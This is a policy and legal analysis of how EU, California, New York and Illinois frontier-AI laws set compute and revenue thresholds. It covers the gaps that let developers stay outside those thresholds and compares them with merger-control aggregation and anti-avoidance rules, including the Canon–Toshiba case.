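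It would be difficult to prove that a developer had understated its training compute. A developer can choose a low utilisation figure and the method that gives the smaller result, and defend each choice separately. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, but a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to submit its calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold, like others, relies on self-reported figures.

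One remedy would be to require notification whenever the top of the developer's own error range exceeds 10^25. A developer with a 30 per cent margin would then have to notify at about 7.7 × 10^24, and one with better measurements could get closer to the threshold before notifying. The drawback is that some developers would notify for models that turn out to be below the threshold.

### Notifying before training

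The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers usually know before the model meets the threshold, because they reserve the chips for a large run in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts. An estimate above 10^25 floating-point operations starts the two-week period.

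A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its total, even after release, because the Commission treats later development by the same developer as part of the same model. If the developer in the worked example first planned to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and no private synthetic data, then decided two months later to generate 2 trillion tokens, it would have two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission.

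The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at it. Developers submit it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Unlike a merger filing, it doesn't start a waiting period, and the developer can begin training at once.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and can't use its safety measures to justify an exemption. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a developer doesn't notify when it should, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the developer. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, when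 it also gained powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A developer's planning determines how early it can know whether a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues had little public information, but thought that developers would typically be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They suggested an early notice once the developer has allocated its computing resources, with more detail after training and again when the model is final. The regulator would learn from an early notice that a large model is coming, but very little about how dangerous it will be, because nobody can test it yet.

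These rules appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not require reopening the law. In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In late July 2026, *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026) still gave 10^23 as the indicator for general-purpose models.

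### California's shorter definition

California's SB 53 deals with counting much more briefly. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Both integer and floating-point operations count. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, so it also has to estimate compute in advance. But the law has no formula, no error margin, and no rules on synthetic data or distillation.

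Scaling the worked example up to 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens shows the difference. Training takes 9 × 10^25 operations. If the developer privately generated 6 × 10^12 of the tokens with a model of the same size, generating them took another 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. In California, the total depends on whether generating data is part of the "original training run", which the statute leaves open.

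*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. A Californian developer that followed this practice would count 9 × 10^25 and conclude that it was below the threshold. A short definition is easier to read and does not need revising for each new technique, but it lets developers interpret the gaps in their own favour.

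### Whether less compute means a weaker model

A compute threshold is hard to avoid only if avoiding it leaves the developer worse off. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it does. With a given design and training method, a model trained with less compute is generally less capable and therefore less risky. A developer that shrinks its training run to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the legislature wanted to exempt. They accept that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but regard this as gradual technical progress, not a way around the rule.

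Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues the opposite in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Companies generally want to grow, so staying under a threshold based on size conflicts with their other interests. But compute costs money, so developers would want to use less of it even without a law, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball's examples include a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters.

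Ball also pointed to Sakana AI, a Japanese company that merged existing open models into a better one with very little new computation. The Commission's rule on merged models covers that case because it counts the training compute of the original models, but the Commission has no comparable rule for models that need less compute because of a better algorithm.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, goes further in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they want regulators to use it as a first filter and to base safety measures on a closer examination of the models that exceed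 it.

The two sides disagree partly because Heim and Koessler assume the training method stays fixed, while Ball and Hooker assume it improves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer that cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24 would make up the loss in about three months. But competitors benefit from the same progress, so a developer that stays under the threshold still falls behind those that don't, which is a real disadvantage if it is trying to build the best model. Ball's argument is strongest for a company content to match last year's best model, since it can stay below the threshold and lose very little.

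Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning and other techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, yet usually use only about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. They concluded that regulators should leave this compute out of the count, because it barely changes the total and is impractical to measure again after every update. The share has since grown in some cases, and Erben and colleagues put it at about 20 per cent of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Leaving out that much could easily decide which side of the threshold a model falls on, so the EU and California were right to include it. But even a complete count can greatly understate how much these techniques add to a model's abilities, because it measures only the compute they use.

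Critics also need to propose a replacement for the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a cheap first filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities, even start-ups whose models almost certainly have none. This is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold as a filter, but it doesn't address dangerous models that the filter misses.

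### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The student can gain abilities that its own training compute alone would not have produced. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a model's abilities from its original training run.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model with 300 billion parameters, then uses another 6 × 10^23 to generate a trillion private tokens with it. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these, takes 1.8 × 10^24. The EU total for the student is 2.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, because the parent's own training doesn't count. If the parent belongs to another company, that company may have duties for the parent, but the student's developer has none of the duties that begin at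 10^25.

Counting the parent's training in full would create a different problem, because every student of that parent would start with 5 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward its total, even a tiny model that can only sort customer emails. Counting a share of the parent's compute would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability came from the parent.

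The evidence also suggests that distilled abilities can be narrow. Erben and colleagues describe research on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning on which models had needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Small models of this kind still seemed to reason less flexibly across subjects. This narrowness limits the problem for general ability, but it is less reassuring if the ability is a dangerous one, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

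### Computation spent when a model is used

Using a trained model also takes computation, known as inference compute. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and selects the best one. Neither the EU nor California counts this computation once the model is in use, although the EU does count inference that produces private training data. Ansari surveyed the EU Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that all three leave out the computation used to run a model once it is in use.

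Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates how much this matters. In the research he cites, ten times as much inference compute often improved results as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. His resulting rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. By the same rule, a model at the EU threshold would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one at California's.

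The rule of thumb doesn't always hold. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain point, although Ord notes that developers were raising this limit quickly. And the user pays for inference with every answer, while a developer pays for training only once. A model that needs 10,000 times the usual computation can't serve millions of people cheaply, but somebody could still afford to use it for a few important tasks, perhaps including a single cyberattack.

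Adding inference compute to the total would be a poor solution, because the total would then mostly measure a model's popularity. A dense model with 300 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If its users generate 100 billion tokens a day, inference alone passes 10^25 FLOP in about 167 days, even if every answer is short and harmless. The developer also couldn't calculate the total before release, so the threshold would lose its main practical advantage.

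Ord suggests keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models with extra training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. A developer would know before release which threshold applied to its model. But the legislature would have to define that extra training. Many developers also now give it to their models routinely, so for them the lower threshold would replace the main one.

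## Deciding whose revenue counts

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The statute, in the copy kept by AGORA, doesn't limit this to revenue from AI or from California. So if a supermarket chain had a subsidiary that trained frontier models, the chain's grocery sales would count toward the $500 million.

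The New York State Senate's text has the same wording as California's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois definitions "materially identical". Any gap in California's wording is therefore likely to matter in all three states.

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies above $500 million in revenue. The details of the definition make no difference to these two, which are now far above the threshold, but they matter for newcomers and for developers that are separate companies yet depend on a much larger one.

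### How $100 million became $500 million

In early July 2025, the bill had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for that month's hearing, listed the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave no separate reason for choosing $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after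 lobbying by the technology industry. The figure looks like the result of bargaining, and nobody seems to have worked out how much revenue a company needs to afford the duties.

The September changes lightened the duties of some developers but added duties for others by creating the lower tier. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had none of a large developer's duties under the July proposal, but under the enacted law it has to publish a short transparency report and report safety incidents. A developer with $300 million would have had the full duties under the July proposal and now has only the light ones.

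### Who is an affiliate

SB 53 treats as a developer's affiliates anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone who has the same controlling owner, even if the control runs through other companies. It doesn't define control, but its wording closely follows American securities regulations, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. California's Corporations Code has a similar definition, so a court would probably adopt something like it, but a developer can't be certain of that.

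If a company owns 80 per cent of a developer, the company's revenue clearly counts, and so does the revenue of its other subsidiaries, because they are all under common control. It is much harder to decide whether an investor's revenue counts when it owns 30 per cent and nobody else owns more than 5, or when it can appoint some directors and veto the budget. The same difficulty arises when a cloud company owns no shares but supplies all of a developer's computing power and is the only seller of its models, or when two companies each own half of a joint venture, so that neither can direct it alone.

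In the law-firm guide *California SB 53*, Acheson and Epstein (2025) advise developers to check their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)", but don't explain how to decide who is an affiliate. "Consolidated" is their reading of the statute, and it can change the result. Suppose a developer sells $300 million of model access to a sister company, which resells it to customers for $350 million. Consolidated accounts leave out sales within the group, so the revenue is $350 million. Adding the two companies' gross revenues gives $650 million, which is above the threshold. The statute refers to what the companies "collectively had", which could mean either total.

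New York's act goes a little further on joint projects. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups of persons acting in concert. Two companies that train a model together could count as one developer, with their revenues added together. SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person".

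### How merger control defines a group

Merger control has had to answer the same questions for decades, because a small subsidiary of a huge company shouldn't count as a small buyer. The HSR rules identify the "ultimate parent entity", a company or individual that nobody else controls, and count it together with everything it controls. An owner controls a corporation if it holds at least 50 per cent of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. For partnerships and limited liability companies, a right to half of the profits is enough. If two companies each own half of a joint venture, both control it, and the sales of both count.

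If SB 53 used this definition, a lawyer could settle most cases in an afternoon by reading the share register and the shareholders' agreement. The drawback is that investors would know exactly how many votes and board seats they could hold without counting as in control. Under the HSR rules, an investor with 49 per cent of the votes and four of nine directors doesn't control the company, however much the company depends on it.

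The HSR rules are weaker on newly formed buyers. Deals worth up to $535.5 million are reportable only if the parties also meet two size thresholds, the larger of which is $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets. A company created to make an acquisition has no regular accounts yet, and the rules let it exclude the cash it will spend on the purchase from its assets. Suppose three funds put equal shares of $400 million into a new company, which spends it all on buying a developer. None of the funds controls the new company, so it is its own ultimate parent, and it has no assets to count without the purchase money, so nobody has to report the deal. If one fund held 60 per cent, that fund's own sales and assets would count.

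SB 53 has a similar gap. A developer founded in March 2026 had no revenue in 2025, so it can't count as large in 2026 unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue. The HSR rules are therefore mostly an example of what to avoid in handling new companies. A legislature could close the gap by also counting the money a new developer has raised.

The EU Merger Regulation adds up the turnover of a company's whole group, which includes its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries. Two companies belong to the same group if one owns more than half of the other's capital, can cast more than half of its votes, can appoint more than half of its board, or has the right to manage its affairs. Sales within the group don't count. Companies also adjust the total for businesses bought or sold since their last accounts. SB 53 has no such adjustment, so it's unclear whether a developer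 that sells a subsidiary in December still has to count the subsidiary's revenue for that year.

The Regulation also uses a broader idea, "decisive influence", to determine whether a deal is a merger. An investor can have decisive influence with a minority stake, for example if it can veto the budget and business plan, or if so few other shareholders vote that it usually wins. The European Commission judges the latter from turnout at past meetings. Heavy dependence on a supplier can contribute, but normally only together with shares or similar links. A decisive influence test in SB 53 would cover many of the minority stakes and board rights that the present wording leaves unclear.

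A test of decisive influence would also be harder to apply, since the answer depends on facts that can change from year to year. American agencies receive around 2,000 merger notifications a year and need a test that gives quick answers. Far fewer developers train models above 10^26 operations, so a state could look at each one closely. The best definition for an AI law would probably always count an owner with 50 per cent or more, and count an owner with less if it had decisive influence.

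### A developer with a 45 per cent owner

Suppose a frontier developer has $300 million in revenue, and a company with $60 billion in revenue owns 45 per cent of it. If the owner's revenue counts, the total is $60.3 billion and the developer is large. Otherwise it is well below the threshold. The result depends on what else the owner has:

| The owner's position | SB 53 | HSR definition | EU group turnover |
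|---|---|---|---|
| No special rights, and nearly all other shareholders vote | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| No special rights, but shareholders usually vote only 80 per cent of the shares | Unclear | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
| Can appoint five of the nine directors | Almost certainly counts | Counts | Counts |
| Must agree with a second owner on the budget and business plan | Unclear | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
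| Has a right to 60 per cent of the profits, and the developer is a limited liability company | Unclear | Counts | Probably doesn't count |

In the second row, the owner casts 45 of every 80 votes, or about 56 per cent, so it wins any ordinary vote without a formal majority. The HSR definition is sometimes the stricter one, as in the last row. An investor that finances an expensive training run may want most of the profits until it has recovered its money, and under the HSR rules a right to those profits can by itself give it control.

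Whether the owner's revenue *should* count depends on why the law exempts small developers. If the law exempts them because they can't afford compliance staff, that reason doesn't apply when an owner can order the developer to comply and pay for it. The reason still applies when a rich investor holds a passive 45 per cent stake, because the developer can't spend the investor's money.

### The one-year lag

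Suppose a frontier developer with no affiliates earns $120 million in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. Throughout 2026 its status depends on the previous year's $120 million, even if it is earning $125 million a month and passes $500 million at the end of April.

This can have lasting effects. If the developer releases a frontier model in October 2026, it only has to publish the short transparency report. In January it needs a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers the October model too. But developers have to publish summaries of risk assessments when they release a model, so it never has to publish them for the October model unless it releases a substantially modified version.

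The lag also applies when revenue falls. If it drops to $400 million in 2027, the developer still counts as large until the end of that year. This is less worrying, because a company that has already written its framework can keep following it fairly cheaply.

SB 53 also allows no time for accountants to close the year's books, which takes weeks, so a developer with about $500 million in revenue might not know on 1 January whether it is large. The HSR rules avoid this problem by using the company's last regularly prepared annual accounts, but that would delay the change further, perhaps until March 2027 in this example. A rolling twelve-month total would bring the change forward. If the developer's revenue is spread evenly within each year, the total passes $500 million in April 2026, more than eight months earlier than under the calendar-year test.

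### Whether revenue is a reasonable measure

The newsletter essay *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the bill passed, argues that a developer's sales are irrelevant if the legislature is worried about what models can do, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. The essay also notes that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately have the full duties, while a specialist AI company with lower sales would not. The essay concedes that in practice nearly all of them will license a model from somebody else.

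That leads to a more practical objection, which is that a large company can leave the regulated work to a small one. A retailer with $60 billion in revenue could arrange for a start-up to train a model for it. If it pays the start-up $600 million for the work, the money is revenue and the start-up becomes large the following year. If it buys shares for $600 million instead, the start-up has the same money to spend but no revenue from the deal. Unless the shares give the retailer control, the start-up stays below the threshold. (Deals in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff raise further problems.)

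AI laboratories often rely on investors' money for years, so the exemption can cover well-funded companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) put the valuation of Elon Musk's company xAI at $80 billion, about 800 times its last annual revenue. This implies revenue of roughly $100 million, a fifth of California's threshold. The affiliate rule would probably have brought xAI over the threshold anyway, because Musk also controlled the rocket company SpaceX, which had billions in revenue. But a laboratory that raised the same money from a dozen venture funds, none of them in control, would have no affiliate whose revenue counted toward the threshold. The HSR size test would handle this case better because it counts assets as well as sales, so a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank would be well above the test's $267.8 million threshold.

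Supporters of the revenue test reply that it protects small firms. *More on SB 53* accepts that there is a practical case for this, since compliance programmes are expensive and could otherwise shield established companies from new competitors. But the argument is rather weak at present, because a company that can train the most advanced models can also afford to write down how it manages risk. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train these models, according to the bill's author, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis.

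The argument should get stronger as computing becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then some of their developers may really be small, with models well behind the best. But a rich laboratory with no product to sell would still be exempt from the heavier duties, even for its most capable model. A legislature that wants to protect small firms should therefore at least add a test of spending or assets.

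SB 53 leaves room for such a change. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers, which would include a laboratory with billions of dollars in cash. However, only the legislature can make the change, because the September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting the law into practice.

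### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the company the main target of the law instead of the model. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. (New York's original act also used a spending test, based on compute costs, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.)

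A spending test would cover the laboratory with few sales, and counting planned spending would largely remove the lag. In January, the fast-growing developer in the earlier example knows its research budget but can't know how much its customers will buy. If it planned to spend $1.2 billion in 2026, the sample definition would cover it a year earlier than SB 53 does.

They argue, as others have, that compute thresholds can miss capable small models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini. They also consider a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether some of the first model's compute should count towards the second. A test based on the company avoids this question, because the developer is covered either way.

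Ball and Ramakrishnan's more original argument concerns risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur or fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies. It might also own a capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, but a manufacturer's conduct doesn't suddenly make a drug riskier after it ships.

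The approach would also change what developers report. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, so developers have to decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest reports at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies the developer has found, plus a report before any major decision that could greatly increase capabilities or risk. SB 53 already requires some of this, since large developers must regularly summarise their assessments of risk from internal use. The law is close to the mixed design that they consider a sensible intermediate step, in which a model brings the company under the law and the duties cover its wider activities.

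A developer could divide its research spending among several companies, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example through the common control tests in banking law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that people would notice such a scheme. The second point is convincing for well-known laboratories. But their sample definition refers only to "an individual or entity" and has no affiliate clause, so SB 53 is better drafted on this point. Relying on courts to combine the companies afterwards would be risky when a sentence in the statute could do it in advance.

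Spending is also harder to define than revenue. If the 45 per cent owner in the earlier example gives the developer cheap computing time, the developer's accounts may show only a small part of what its research cost. When engineers work on both products and new models, the developer has to decide how much of their time to count towards each, and a developer close to the threshold can choose the split that suits it.

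Bommasani and colleagues' objection to thresholds based on a developer's size applies to spending as much as to revenue. The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal government to define frontier models by their capabilities and to keep updating the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a capability test would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. They also doubt that anyone can yet define those capabilities well enough, and they expect many of them to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

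They are less confident about dangerous models from companies far behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, raises the possibility of several thresholds, one for general capabilities and others for particular risks. Meeting any one of them would bring a system under the rules. A small developer of a specialised biology model could then fall under the law however little it earned or spent, if regulators had a reliable test for the biological risk.

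## Rules against splitting, staging and last-minute redesign

Even if the law carefully defines whose figures count, a firm can divide a deal into smaller steps. It can buy a business in two halves that each fall below the notification threshold, or pay the full price now and take formal ownership later. It can also redesign the deal when an authority objects. Merger control has two kinds of rule against this. Aggregation rules add certain steps together, whatever the parties intended. Anti-avoidance rules let an authority disregard the form of a deal if the parties chose it to escape or delay a filing.

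### The European two-year rule

When a company sells only part of its business, the EU Merger Regulation counts only that part's turnover on the seller's side. On its own, this would give sellers a reason to split a business into pieces. Article 5(2) of the Regulation (European Union, 2004) therefore treats two or more such sales between the same parties within two years as a single merger, which arises on the date of the last sale.

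Suppose a buyer has €8 billion in worldwide turnover, half of it spread across the EU. It wants two businesses that belong to the same seller. Each has €150 million in EU turnover, all of it in France and Germany. Neither purchase meets the Regulation's main test alone, because each business is below the €250 million line for EU turnover. (The alternative test doesn't apply either, since it requires sales in at least three member states.)

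If the buyer completes the first purchase in March 2026 and agrees the second in February 2027, Article 5(2) adds them together. The two businesses' combined EU turnover is €300 million, above the €250 million threshold, so the buyer must notify the European Commission before completing the second purchase. The Commission may then have to review a business that the buyer has already owned for a year. If the second purchase takes place in April 2028, the two-year period has ended and Article 5(2) doesn't apply.

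Nobody has to prove why the parties split the deal. The rule applies even if the seller thought of the second sale only after the first had gone well. This makes the rule easy to enforce, but it also catches some innocent deals. Firms know exactly how long they have to wait, but in the meantime the seller has to keep running a business it wants to sell, and the buyer may lose it to somebody else.

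The buyer could remove that risk by signing a contract at the start to buy both businesses. But EU law also treats linked transactions as one merger, with no two-year limit. The law firm Willkie reports that an EU court set two conditions for this: none of the transactions would go ahead without the others, and together they give control to the same buyer or buyers.

Article 5(2) has a larger gap, because it covers only purchases from the same seller. A chain that buys dialysis clinics one at a time from independent owners never has to add the purchases together, although the effect on patients may be the same as if it had bought all the clinics at once.

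### The American rules

Under § 801.13 of the American HSR rules, in the copy on LegalFix, a buyer adds the shares it already holds in a company to the ones it is about to buy, no matter how long ago it acquired them. If it holds $100 million of shares and wants another $40 million, the deal counts as $140 million, above the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million.

The rule for assets, such as factories or brands, is weaker. It adds purchases from the same seller together only if they fall within 180 days of each other. In an official example reproduced by CustomsMobile, a buyer acquires some of a company's assets and then, within 180 days, some of its shares. The rules don't add the two together, because the second purchase is of shares. Detailed aggregation rules tend to have such gaps, which a well-advised buyer can find.

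For this reason the American rules also contain a general anti-avoidance clause, § 801.90. If parties use a transaction or other device for the purpose of avoiding the HSR Act, the agencies disregard it and apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

The Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010) gives the example of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner sells them to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the example's $50 million threshold, and § 801.13 doesn't add them up because the seller no longer holds the stores already sold when the next sale takes place. Since the parties appear to have used five contracts to avoid filing, the agencies treat the sales as one $60 million deal. Article 5(2) would combine the five sales regardless of the parties' purpose.

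| Rule | What it adds together | Time limit | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Merger Regulation, Article 5(2) | Purchases of businesses from the same seller | Two years | No |
| HSR § 801.13, shares | All the shares a buyer will hold in the same company | None | No |
| HSR § 801.13, assets | Purchases of assets from the same seller | 180 days | No |
| HSR § 801.90 | Any steps or devices that hide the substance of a deal | None | Yes |

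### When a structure is an avoidance device

The American agencies have rarely used § 801.90. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) traces the cases back to the late 1980s, when the threshold was $15 million and a filing alerted the target company to the buyer's interest. Some investors arranged for an investment bank to buy shares that the investors could later take over at an agreed price. The combined value of the bank's and the investor's shares exceeded the threshold, but the rules did not count them together because the bank and the investor belonged to different groups. The government alleged that the banks were acting as the investors' agents. The investors settled, including Donald Trump, who agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000.

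Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership instead. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. The partnership was new and no partner controlled it, so it did not meet the size test. Beazer then filed for its main takeover bid, completed the takeover, and bought out the two institutions on terms they had agreed in advance. It paid a penalty of $760,000 in 1992.

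A new company with no controlling owner can also be lawful. HSF Kramer discuss one in which two investors hold 49 per cent each and an unrelated third party holds 2 per cent. If the third party really keeps its stake, they see no basis for applying § 801.90, even if the investors chose the split to avoid filing. The rule could apply if the investors have arranged to take over the 2 per cent later.

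FTC staff have proposed a simpler test, under which a structure fails if the benefit that motivates it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax saving would pass, even if it also delayed the filing. The staff add that there is no violation unless the substance of the deal is reportable. Without that condition, the lawful version of the 49 per cent company would fail the test. Somebody who deliberately buys shares worth slightly less than the threshold does not violate § 801.90, because the purchase really is that small.

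An authority therefore needs to show both a purpose of avoiding filing and a difference between the deal's form and its substance. The second is usually easier to prove from the contracts. In the cases so far, HSF Kramer finds signs such as a party holding shares without any economic interest in them, a price paid almost in full before filing, and ownership changing hands again after clearance.

Federal Trade Commission staff have also closed a loophole they had created. A target company with a lot of cash can pay its shareholders a special dividend just before the sale, which lowers the price and may bring it below the threshold. In 2003 the staff advised that such dividends could never be avoidance devices, but they later withdrew that advice. If an authority promises that a type of transaction will never count as avoidance, firms can use that type of transaction to get around the rule.

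### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems was far above the thresholds, and both companies expected to notify it. They staged the deal so that Canon could pay Toshiba before the authorities finished their reviews.

In 2015 Toshiba admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its accounts, it needed to sell its medical subsidiary and record the proceeds by 31 March 2016, the end of its financial year. It was still negotiating with Canon in late February, which left too little time to obtain merger clearance in every country. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) describes what the two companies did instead. The European dates come from the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (2022).

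| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Lawyers for the two companies have another law firm set up MS Holding, a company with about $300 in capital |
| 15 March | Toshiba converts its stake in the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options on new voting shares |
| 17 March | MS Holding buys the 20 voting shares for about $900, and Canon buys the non-voting share and the options for about $6.1 billion |
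| August | Canon notifies the European Commission |
| September | The Commission clears the deal |
| 19 December | Canon exercises the options, for about $1 in total |
| About 21 December | The subsidiary buys back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price |

On paper, MS Holding owned all the voting shares from March to December, but it would receive a fixed price however the business performed. Canon would gain or lose as the subsidiary's value changed, and it couldn't get its $6.1 billion back even if an authority blocked the purchase. The Department of Justice therefore treated Canon as the real owner from 17 March. Neither purchase was reportable on its own, since MS Holding had paid only $900 and Canon had bought no voting shares.

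The Department of Justice had asked for at least $6.36 million from each company. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes, according to the Department's *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million*. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million in June 2019, part of it for failing to notify the deal in time and the rest for carrying it out before clearance.

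Canon challenged the European fines, arguing that it couldn't have carried out the merger early because it did not control the subsidiary until it exercised the options. On 18 May 2022 the General Court of the European Union rejected this, holding that a company breaks the rule as soon as it takes a step that contributes to a lasting change of control, even if it gains control later. The court also approved a practical test for whether several transactions form one merger, based on whether the parties would have entered into each of them alone. Canon probably wouldn't have paid billions for one non-voting share and some options with no prospect of owning the company.

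White & Case's note *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* calls the ruling far-reaching. Canon didn't run the subsidiary before clearance, and at most it could have influenced who would buy the subsidiary if an authority had refused. The Commission had also cleared the deal without conditions. These are fair points about harm, but merger review is supposed to take place while the authority can still stop the sale. By the time Canon notified the Commission, Toshiba had been paid and no longer had any interest in the business. If the Commission had found a problem, it could not simply have left the subsidiary with Toshiba.

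The penalties were small compared with what the companies gained. The European fines came to about 0.5 per cent of the price, and the American penalties to less than 0.1 per cent. Both came more than three years after Toshiba had recorded the sale in its accounts. A company in similar trouble might well decide that the structure was worth the penalties. The authorities also learned of the deal from others. Canon was already in contact with the Commission about the purchase, and an anonymous complainant approached the Commission in the same month as the sale.

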